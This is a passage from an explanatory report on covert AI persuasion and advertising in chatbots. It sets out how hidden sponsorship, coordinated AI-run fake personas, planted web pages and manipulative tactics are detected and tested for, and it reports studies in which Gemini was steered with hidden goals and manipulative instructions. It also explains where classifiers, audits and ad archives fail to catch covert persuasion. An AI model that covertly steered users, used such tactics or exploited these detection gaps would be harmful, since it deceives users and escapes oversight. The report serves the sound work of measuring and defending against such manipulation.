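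The writer mainly concluded that "persuasion is thermostatic", meaning that the harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back. But the persuaders won the contest, which makes this an odd conclusion. It was also a single case, and the subject had invited the attempts and decided the outcome. One commenter objected that peer pressure works the other way, because each person who joins in makes it harder for the next to refuse, and that most adverts provoke no reaction.

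Both patterns could apply to the plum drink. Tea companies would notice their sales falling and advertise in response. If their ads undid 60% of a ten-point gain, 4 points would remain. But if every two new plum drinkers won over one more person on average, and those converts did the same, the 4 points would grow to 8. The gain would probably stay close to 4 points if people have the drink alone at their desks, but it could grow much larger if they bring it to parties.

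## Finding hidden or coordinated persuasion in use

The tea companies could see and answer a billboard campaign for the plum drink. But if its maker promoted it through people's own assistants, the tea companies would see only that their sales had fallen, which a cold summer could also explain. Users would be little help, since most of the readers whom chatbots steered towards sponsored books reported no bias. Asking the chatbot doesn't work either. When a trade reporter tried this in February 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT's answer was wrong, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*.

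An investigator can study the content and wording of chatbots' answers, the delivery of ads, the accounts that spread a message, or public opinion. Evidence closer to the chatbot makes it easier to trace a cause but harder to tell whether anyone changed their mind.

### Asking the same question many times

An audit tests a working system from outside by sending it chosen queries and comparing the answers. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) audited shopping advice this September. They took 117 short questions about products that real people had typed into chatbots, and sent each question three times to each of five services: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, Google Search, and the two companies' APIs, the connections that software developers use. The 1,755 attempts produced 1,536 answers.

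The consumer versions named a product in 700 answers. Among these, 79% of ChatGPT's answers expressed a preference in the first person ("my pick"), compared with 7% of Gemini's and 2% of those from Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT's answers also called a product the best more often (73%, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews). ChatGPT's answers therefore sound much more like a sales pitch, but this isn't evidence that anyone paid for the recommendations. The audit used logged-out sessions, and OpenAI says it shows ads only to people who are logged in.

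The products changed from one attempt to the next. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of products that two answers share divided by the number of distinct products across the two. ChatGPT's average was 0.178, so two answers that list five products each would typically share only one or two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

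One answer therefore proves little, because even a chatbot with no sponsors might recommend a certain jeweller in 20% of its answers about engagement rings. If an auditor asks that chatbot ten times, the chance that the jeweller appears in six or more answers is only 0.6%, so such a result would look like strong evidence of favouritism. But if she checks 500 brands with the same 20% rate, about three will appear that often by chance. She would need to retest those three with fresh answers before accusing anybody.

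Detecting a smaller bias takes many more answers. To detect a rise from 20% to 25% reliably, she would need about 1,100 answers from each version of the chatbot. Testing several kinds of user multiplies the number of answers needed. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand recommendations, combined 80 questions with four kinds of user (three invented buyers and one with no description), two search settings, ten repeats and three chatbots, for a total of 19,200 answers.

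Auditors can learn the most by comparing versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether advertising could have affected them. ChatGPT's more expensive plans, such as Plus and Pro, carry no ads, so an auditor could compare their answers with those on the free plan, but subscribers to those plans may also get a different model. Auditors often use the API because it is easier to control, but it is a poor substitute for the website. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to both within a third of a second, ChatGPT's two answers shared no source websites in 61% of cases.

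An auditor can also test for hidden persuasion by rewording a request. Maier and colleagues found that models given a hint to favour a sponsor mostly stopped doing so when the user asked for a neutral comparison. If a chatbot stops favouring a brand when asked for such a comparison, the auditor has a reason to look further. A change of format can also alter an honest answer, so she would have to run the same test on a chatbot she knows has no sponsors.

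These methods work best on questions that the auditor thinks to ask. The covert chatbot that argued about universal basic income raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and only where it was relevant. An auditor who sent 100 ordinary questions might see three mentions and think nothing of them. Audits of single questions would also miss anything that depends on a longer exchange. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ad system uses a language model to interpret what someone wants over several turns of a conversation. A hidden bias could depend on the same information.

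### Classifiers for covert advertising

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, in this case answers with and without promotion. Unlike an audit, it can examine a single answer, so it could run in a browser and warn the user.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained seven classifiers to detect ads, using a public collection of answers from AI search services. About a third of the answers contained ads that language models had written into them. The researchers then had newer models write ads for the same products in other styles, to imitate an advertiser trying to avoid detection. The hardest to spot were covert ads with a rational appeal, which slip in the product's name with a factual reason to buy it.

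The table includes three of the seven to show the range. The first two columns of figures give the share of ads found. The last two are calculated from the published results, the final one on the assumption that one answer in a thousand contains a hidden ad.

| Classifier | Familiar ads | Covert, rational ads by newer models | Clean answers wrongly flagged | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
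| ModernBERT, which labels each word | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.2% | about 30% |
| MiniLM, which judges pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% | 1.0% | 6% |
| Random forest, which looks only at which words occur | 91.4% | 43.0% | 5.3% | 0.8% |

The best classifier performed almost as well after the change of style, but the random forest, which is simple enough to run on almost any device, missed more than half of the new ads.

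Even the best one would flag mostly clean answers if hidden ads were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 answers contained an ad, the classifier would find 99 of them but would also flag about 220 of the 99,900 clean answers. In the experiment, 99.5% of its flags were correct, but 31% of the test answers had ads. A regulator could still use such a classifier to choose which answers a person should read, but not to issue fines.

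These figures also come from ads that a model inserted into finished answers, and each ad named what it was advertising. In the auction design where a jeweller's bid makes certain words slightly more likely, there may be no separate passage to find. The chatbots in the book experiment persuaded partly by describing rival books flatly, which a classifier trained to detect enthusiasm would miss.

More fundamentally, the wording of a sentence doesn't show whether someone paid for it. "FUN Flights often has cheap last-minute seats" could be an honest tip or a paid one. A classifier can estimate whether text reads like promotion, but detecting payment requires other evidence.

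### Who receives which ads

Labelled ads are easier to count. In *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa report what they call the first empirical study of ads in a chatbot's public interface. They used 91 simulated accounts, with details suggesting neighbourhoods of different incomes and racial make-up, to hold more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts. The accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa also discuss the study in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Brookings Institution, 2026).

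The ads were clearly separate from the answers, which supports that part of OpenAI's description. But accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. For each extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were multiplied by 0.98, which compounds to a fall of about 64% over a gap of $50,000. Because the published figure is rounded, the fall could be anywhere from 53% to 72% on that account alone.

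Lurie and colleagues do not conclude that OpenAI targets poorer people. The simulated users may have talked about different things, or advertisers may have bid more for some audiences. The effective sample for income is also closer to 91 accounts than to 127,000 conversations, because all of an account's conversations share the same neighbourhood. They found no clear effect of race, but the study was too small to rule one out.

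Several marketing companies have tried to measure how often ChatGPT shows ads, with very different results. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* covers 401,000 prompts from late May and early June. Deda's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026) covers 50,006 shopping-related prompts. Writesonic (2026) found ads in 47.7% of American responses on 26 May, after months of almost none. All three could be right about their own prompts, but someone who compared one company's figure for May with another's for August could easily report a large rise or fall that never happened.

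Odd ads can also cause false alarms. A user who sees a strangely personal ad may suspect that ChatGPT has been reading her email, when the system has only matched the ad poorly to her question. About one in seven of the ads in Deda's data were no more relevant to the question than a randomly paired ad. For questions about relationships and about news and politics, the share was over half, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026).

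Simulated accounts also have problems, which are best known from research on social media. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), TikTok banned five of the team's automated accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team could not run the audit there. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), only 826 of the 1,120 planned accounts passed the sign-up checks. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the ads TikTok shows to minors, notes that its simulated teenagers were new to the service and had one interest each, unlike real teenagers.

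These audits would also miss ads aimed at customer lists, because a simulated person with a new email address isn't on any advertiser's list. By buying ads, Cox (2026) found that ChatGPT advertisers can upload email addresses and phone numbers and aim ads at the people they belong to (*How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*). OpenAI requires a list to match at least 25,000 users, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026).

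Researchers could look for hidden persuasion in data donated by real users, whose accounts have years of genuine use. Donors can install a browser extension that records what they see, or export their chat history and send it to researchers. But donors aren't typical users, and many people would reasonably refuse to share conversations about their health or marriage. Even a large panel can miss a narrow campaign. OpenAI has declared about 159 million monthly ChatGPT users in the European Union, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised*. If an ad went to 25,000 of them, a random panel of 10,000 donors would include between one and two recipients on average, with a 21% chance of including none.

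A public ad archive solves that problem, because the company has to list every ad, however few people saw it. European law requires the largest services to keep one, showing each ad, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. ChatGPT's archive is due in January 2027, along with the other duties that AI News describes. But if a company removes an ad because it is illegal or breaks the company's rules, the archive must give the reason for the removal and leave out the ad's content and the names of the advertiser and payer, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Researchers studying deceptive campaigns would therefore find the least information about those the company had caught.

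Deletion causes a similar problem with the data that social networks supply to researchers. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared this data with what simulated users had seen before the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. The researchers requested the data weeks or months later, so posts that had disappeared by then counted as missing. Anyone looking for a short campaign needs to save the evidence while it runs. For ads that ChatGPT rewrites automatically, an archive would also have to keep every version, not just the advertiser's original.

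An archive contains only what the company classifies as advertising, which leaves out anything that nobody paid it to promote.

### Fake people and planted pages

Some campaigns don't involve the chatbot's owner. The people running them create many fake personas, or publish large numbers of web pages for chatbots to find.

Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025) describes a company that sold political influence to several clients. The company used Claude to run accounts for more than 100 invented people on X and Facebook. Claude wrote in their voices and decided when each should comment on, like or share a real person's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The operator seems to have wanted the accounts to sound moderate and build long relationships rather than attract attention, but nobody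 measured whether they changed any opinions.

Anthropic could catch the operation because a single customer was directing all the accounts through its model. To people on X, the accounts looked unrelated. If the operator had run an open model on its own computers, no AI company would have had records linking the accounts, and the social networks would have had to find the connection themselves.

Investigators usually look for accounts that behave too similarly. Suppose 10,000 accounts each comment on 100 posts, chosen independently and at random from 10,000 posts. Two accounts will have one post in common on average. A pair with ten in common looks coordinated, since the chance of that is only about one in 20 million. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so two or three pairs will probably have ten in common by chance. Real people also don't choose posts at random, and the fans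 of one football club may all comment on the same posts within minutes. Investigators used to rely on copied text too, but a language model can give every account its own wording.

The best-documented example of planted content is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. The network put out some 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone reads them. Two of its English-language sites had roughly 1,000 visitors a month each, according to traffic figures cited by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. One explanation is that the articles are meant for the programs that collect text for AI systems.

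Estimates of how well this works vary with the questions researchers ask the chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez, of NewsGuard, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots with different questions and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network. Most of these answers concerned obscure subjects on which reliable sites had published little. NewsGuard's prompts were deliberately difficult, and some were written as if by a user who wanted to spread the claim. The 33% figure is therefore a fair warning about what chatbots can be led to repeat, while the lower figures are probably closer to what an ordinary user would see. Neither team could count how many users asked such questions.

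A commercial version needs much less material. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) studies it in a controlled experiment that replaces one sentence in each of 1,000 informative articles with a sentence that mentions a brand, then checks whether AI search systems find the altered page and pass the mention on. The researchers fix the brand for each article beforehand, so they can't choose the brands that fit most easily. An investigator looking at real web pages has no unaltered copy to compare them with, and a brand may appear in many articles because people like it.

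Users noticed Grok's claims about South Africa in May 2025 within hours, because the claims were off topic, public and much the same for everybody. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing the prompts. The incident shows that one person with access to a prompt can reach a huge audience at once. It is a poor guide to how quickly people would notice a competent attempt, in which the messages would be on topic, private and varied in wording. When researchers in Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum for four months, the moderators found out from the researchers.

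### Measuring public opinion

One could measure whether people's views have changed, without examining the messages. This would detect a campaign in any channel, as long as its effect was large enough to see.

The rule of thumb for sizing a shopping experiment is a rounded form of a more general formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a yes-or-no question with opinion near 50%, σ² is 0.25. Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point then requires about 39,000 people per group, while most opinion polls survey about 1,000 people.

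Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so detecting the half-point shift estimated for a covert instruction in every company's chatbot would take about 157,000 people per group. Detecting the 0.04-point shift estimated for Claude alone would take about 25 million per group.

Attitude scales are more sensitive than yes-or-no questions. Detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the size of the covert effect on support for basic income, requires about 13,600 people per group. That experiment barely detected it with far smaller groups, which was possible because the researchers had asked the same people before. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r². If r is 0.8, about 4,900 people per group are enough. This is the main argument for a panel, a fixed group of people who answer the same questions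 for years. But panels lose members, and repeated questioning may make those who stay think harder about the questions.

To tell whether a campaign changed opinion, an investigator needs to compare the people it reached with people it couldn't reach. ChatGPT's advertising allows this comparison because it arrived in different countries at different times. According to OpenAI, it reached 31 countries in Europe in late August and 26 more countries in October (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). Suppose the share of people who want a certain phone rises from 50% to 53% in the countries that get ads and from 50% to 52% in those still waiting. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 1 point. If the investigator surveys different people before and after the ads arrive, she needs about 78,000 in each of the four samples to detect that effect, because all four add noise.

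Even that isn't enough, because local events also affect tastes in each country. If tastes in each country drift by about 2 points between surveys for unrelated reasons, comparing 31 countries with 31 others can't reliably detect an effect below about 1.4 points, however many people she surveys. Adding countries would help, but there are only so many. OpenAI also chose the launch order, presumably for business reasons, so the early countries may already have been changing faster.

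Without a comparison group, almost any change can look like proof. *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, examined 206,412 responses and found that citations per response rose from 5.7 to 10.4 at the start of December 2025. Seer called this a "smoking gun" for preparations to sell ads. It may have been, but OpenAI often changes its products, and better search would also produce more citations. Seer also reports that 55.8% of its brands lost visibility, but that is 24 of 43, about what tossing a coin for each brand would give.

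### Why even advertisers struggle to tell

Advertisers find it hard to measure the effect of their ads, even though they know what they paid, when the ads ran and how much they sold. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 randomised experiments by large American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. For the typical campaign, the 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so the data couldn't distinguish a large loss from a large profit.

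This is because most people buy nothing in a given week and a few spend a lot. In Lewis and Rao's example, the average customer spends $7 during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, and advertising costs 14 cents per person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as margin, the ads must add 28 cents of sales per person to break even and 35 cents to earn a 25% return. By the formula above, an experiment needs about 720,000 people per group to distinguish a 35-cent increase from zero, but about 18 million to distinguish it from 28 cents and so tell the retailer whether the ads earn that return or only break even.

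A seller can therefore run a covert campaign for years without knowing whether it works, so a company's willingness to pay for one is weak evidence that it does. An outsider who has no sales records and doesn't know when the campaign started would find its effect even harder to measure. The effects are not always this small. The 41-point effect in the book experiment would show up with a few dozen people. Effects are harder to detect in ordinary life because few of the people who see a recommendation are about to buy.

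OpenAI is working with measurement companies on experiments that show ads in some areas and not in others, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). This is the right way to measure how many customers the ads bring in. Some of the early results quoted there are weaker evidence. For example, WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer with ChatGPT ads than with search ads, but that figure counts customers who might have joined anyway.

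### What records an outsider would need

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. An outside audit could disprove this by finding a large and consistent bias, but it could hardly confirm it, because however many unbiased answers the audit found, answers to questions it didn't ask could still be biased.

The most useful record would come from an experiment that only the company can run. In a random share of conversations, the company would switch off everything connected with advertising, including the ad auction and any information about advertisers, and save the answers. An outsider would then compare how often each advertiser appears with the system on and off. Detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5% of answers would require about 58,000 relevant conversations in each group. ChatGPT has more than a billion users a week, so the company could collect these very quickly.

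That experiment would not detect any brand preferences the model had learned in post-training, because they would affect both groups equally. The outsider would therefore also need to know which signals the company rewarded in training, especially whether they included ad clicks, revenue or purchases. She would want earlier versions' answers to the same questions and a dated list of advertisers, to see whether brands became more prominent in the answers after they started paying.

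Two further records cover the stages between the model and the user. One is a history of the system prompt, with every version, its date and the name of whoever changed it. This would have explained the Grok incident in minutes. The other is a log of the web pages that the search tool found, because someone could bias an answer by manipulating the search. Citations can't replace this log because they can leave out most of those pages. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT's API returned about 37 pages per question and cited about three.

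Finally, the outsider must be able to confirm that the records describe the system people are using. xAI's published prompts are welcome, but readers have to trust that Grok is running them. An inspector with access to the company's servers could check this by sending a few thousand questions to both the recorded version and the public one, then testing whether the answers differ more than chance would explain.

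## Testing a model's power to manipulate before release

Audits and opinion panels can detect a persuasion campaign only once it has started. Before releasing a model, its developer can test whether it will try to persuade people of something harmful, how often it uses manipulative tactics, and whether it changes what people believe or do. A model can do badly on one of these tests and well on another. A chatbot might agree to recruit for a terrorist group but write leaflets that convince nobody, while an investment chatbot that never frightens or flatters anyone could still persuade people to move a lot of money.

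### Willingness to persuade

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, tested how willing models are to attempt persuasion. The researchers gave each model a statement to argue for and a user's first reply, then counted how often it tried to persuade the user, however good the attempt was. The topics ranged from whether cake is better than pie to terrorist recruitment. The test targets a gap in safety training. Leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many agreed to persuade someone else to commit it.

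In August 2025, four leading models tried to persuade almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories. On topics that nearly everyone would call harmful, the model that tried least often still did so in about a quarter of cases. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were close to zero on the harmful topics, though they still argued for conspiracy theories in at least 80% of cases. Google's rate on the harmful topics rose from 35% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro to nearly all cases with Gemini 3 Pro.

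The Gemini figure depends on the test's set-up. When Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from the prompt, including one telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, the rate fell to 75%. It was about 90% when the model did little reasoning before answering and about 25% when it did a lot. The rate also rose and fell across earlier releases of Gemini Pro, with no clear trend. All three companies have since released newer models, so these rates are mainly a reason to retest every release. The GPT and Claude results also show that a developer can train a model to refuse.

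A willingness test is less useful for advertising, because almost any model will try to sell a phone, which is legitimate. Developers would need to test whether the model will mislead the customer, which varies with the task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to office work. They ranked the models in each setting by how often each one manipulated, then compared the rankings across settings. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Each comparison is noisy with only six models, but the results show no sign of a general tendency to manipulate that one benchmark could measure.

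The causes of manipulation also varied. A model's instructions and incentives mattered most when it could gain by misstating what it would do later, while the difficulty of the task mattered most when it could gain by misstating a fact.

*CogManip* (2026), which scores 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios, found higher scores among some of the most capable models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 was an exception, which suggests that manipulation does not have to increase with ability.

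### Google DeepMind's experiments on people

Google DeepMind has studied all but the first of these questions in experiments with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

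Participants first gave a position from 0 to 100. They rated a policy, divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **No AI:** they read a set of cards.
- **Non-explicit steering:** they talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal but also an instruction not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
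- **Explicit steering:** they talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

The cards were one-sided too. The results therefore show what a chatbot adds to one-sided text, which is less than its whole effect.

After at least five exchanges, or after reading the cards, participants gave their position again. They could then donate some of their bonus money to a campaign group, stake an extra dollar on their investment plan, or trade some of the money for a trial of the supplement. Participants believed the money was at stake, but the researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told them so at the end.

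The percentages below come from the published counts. "Switched" covers people who started on the other side, and "strengthened" covers people who already agreed or were neutral and then moved at least half the remaining distance. The last column compares each kind of steering with the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit | Explicit | Odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 and 2.10 |
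| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 and 1.46 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 and 3.44 |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 and 4.76 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 and 1.52 |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 and 1.42 |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 and 1.04 |
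| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 and 1.16 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In finance, 35% of the people who read the cards switched, giving odds of 0.54, and 65% of those in the explicit condition did, giving odds of 1.87. The odds ratio is 3.44, although the share of people who switched less than doubled.

The chatbots changed people's actions less than their beliefs. The finance chatbots raised the share of people staking their bonus by 8 to 10 percentage points, while the differences in donations and supplement trials were too small to distinguish from chance. In the policy experiments, 39% to 40% of those who talked to a chatbot agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. Chatbots did not detectably change how many people asked to see a financial or health adviser.

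The finance result shows influence more clearly than harm. The staked dollar could double, stay the same or halve. If these outcomes were equally likely, it would be worth $1.17 on average, so taking the bet was reasonable. The measure also appears to count anyone who bet on their own final plan, whichever fund the chatbot had promoted. Some people may have bet because they felt more expert after a long talk about funds.

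### Finance, health and the cards

Part of the difference between finance and health comes from the cards. Among people who already agreed, explicit steering strengthened the views of 49% in finance and 59% in health, so the health chatbot did better in absolute terms. Its odds ratio is lower because the health cards had almost the same effect as the chatbot, while the finance cards had very little. Akbulut and colleagues presented the health cards as focus group reviews and the finance cards as analysts' opinions, and they suspect that participants found the reviews more convincing.

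The cards can't explain everything, because the finance chatbot also had the highest share of people switching sides. One possible reason is that a conversation helps people with technical details that a card leaves unexplained. The health chatbot also seems to have been worse at conversation. Without explicit steering, people rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers think its safety training on health may have made it stick to the information in its instructions. The results therefore don't show that people are more gullible about money than about medicine.

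Indian participants differed from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, and British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to commit money on policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their views. But these comparisons combine people who read cards with people who talked to a chatbot, so they don't establish whether AI was more or less persuasive in India.

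### Frequent tactics, uncertain success

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and casting doubt on other sources. It detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet similar shares of people switched sides, 49% in one condition and 46% in the other, and chance could explain the gap.

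One reason is that some tactics may backfire. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person agreeing, while those that attacked another group or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to. These correlations are exploratory, and the model could have used guilt because the person was already resisting. Another likely reason is that Gemini could use ordinary arguments in both conditions, and information accounted for much of the persuasion in the earlier political experiments.

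Health is a partial exception. The share of people who switched rose from 41% to 55% with explicit steering, which is more than chance would explain. The tactics themselves may not be the cause, because the chatbots also differed in that only the other one had to avoid deception and making things up. Nobody counted the tactics in the health conversations.

Counting manipulative tactics is also hard. Measured against ordinary human raters, the AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. Experts barely agreed with the judge, and they agreed with the ordinary raters no more than expected by chance. A developer that reports only the rate of manipulative replies is therefore relying on a figure that is hard to measure and does not reliably predict whether manipulation succeeds.

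### Simulated people

Experiments on 10,000 people are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically test whether an AI could talk participants into violence. A cheaper method is to have one language model try to persuade another that plays a person.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) checked how well such simulations match real people. They used r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people publicly mark replies that changed their minds. They made 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 posts, each pair with one reply that had worked and one that had not. Eight language models played the original poster and judged every reply separately.

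The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Half of these replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The models' kappa scores ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, which means they were right between 54% and 59% of the time.

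The errors would also distort a safety test. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%, when real people had accepted exactly half. The same persuader could therefore look strong or weak depending on which model simulated the audience. Averaging several models would not help much, because they agreed with each other considerably more than with people.

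People were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material, whereas the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals. A developer that trained or tested a persuader on an audience of such models would draw the wrong conclusions about what persuades people.

These scores may slightly understate the models' ability, because whether a particular Reddit user changes their mind depends on much that isn't in the post. The study did not ask people to make the same predictions, and they might not have scored close to 1 either.

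Benchmarks built on simulated people also give very different scores to the same model. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) tested DeepSeek as the persuader on four of them. Using a simple method, DeepSeek succeeded 99.3% of the time on one, about 80% on two others and 19.5% on the paper's own benchmark. That last score fell to 4.9% when a different model played the audience and judged the result.

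Their simulated people are harder to persuade because each has a personal history. Two of them might both find camping exhausting, one because the tent leaked and the other because she did all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent would address only the first complaint. The benchmark also counts a success only if the simulated person accepts with no remaining conditions. This harder test may be more realistic, but a low score alone doesn't prove it. The benchmark ranked three persuasion methods in the same order with all three audience models, so simulations may be useful for comparing methods even if their success rates mean little.

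Another problem is that tests with simulated participants may not match tests with real people. In DeepMind's simulations, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering, more than twice the rate with real people. The researchers attribute the difference to simulated people behaving differently in conversation, but they were also free to prompt the model more aggressively because no real person would read the replies.

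### What developers do with the results

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies it to models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. Google would release such a model only after an internal body had reviewed a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for these models, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself.

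The framework sets no numerical threshold for "substantially" or "severe". An increase from 35% to 65% in the share of people who switch funds sounds substantial, but nobody was seriously harmed, so the decision depends on Google's judgement about harm outside the laboratory. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

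Google's earlier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model manipulated more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it did so more effectively. Kowal and colleagues object that people's average odds of switching sides had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the test was too small to tell whether the rise was real. They think a real increase is the most likely explanation. When a test can't settle the question, a safety report should at least give the largest increase that the test could have missed.

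OpenAI used to track persuasion as a severe risk, though mainly through ratings of persuasiveness. In April 2025 it dropped the category from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy on dangerous abilities, on the grounds that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds OpenAI's reason for the change unconvincing, since the old framework's highest level described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. He accepts that society must do much of the defending, but doesn't think this excuses the company from testing.

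*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in September, as its *Path to Astra* shows.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets out three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It says OpenAI is still at an early stage in assessing this risk, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

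There is a good case for monitoring, which is how Anthropic caught the customer behind the fake political personas. No test of the model could have done so. But a company's monitoring is a weaker safeguard when the company gains from the persuasion, and it doesn't reach open models. OpenAI also promises in its *Model Spec* (2025) not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the newest version keeps this promise and the other red lines. Such a promise doesn't set a level of ability at which the company must act.

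*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out that when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, comparable frameworks at other companies did not include it either. The frameworks that Anthropic, Meta and xAI published in 2025 focused on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and none set a threshold for persuasive ability.

The European code goes further by naming harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. This covers attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The code dates from July 2025, and companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code therefore gives most of the large developers a reason to test for manipulation,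 though OpenAI's response shows that such an assessment can remain exploratory.

### From one conversation to a population

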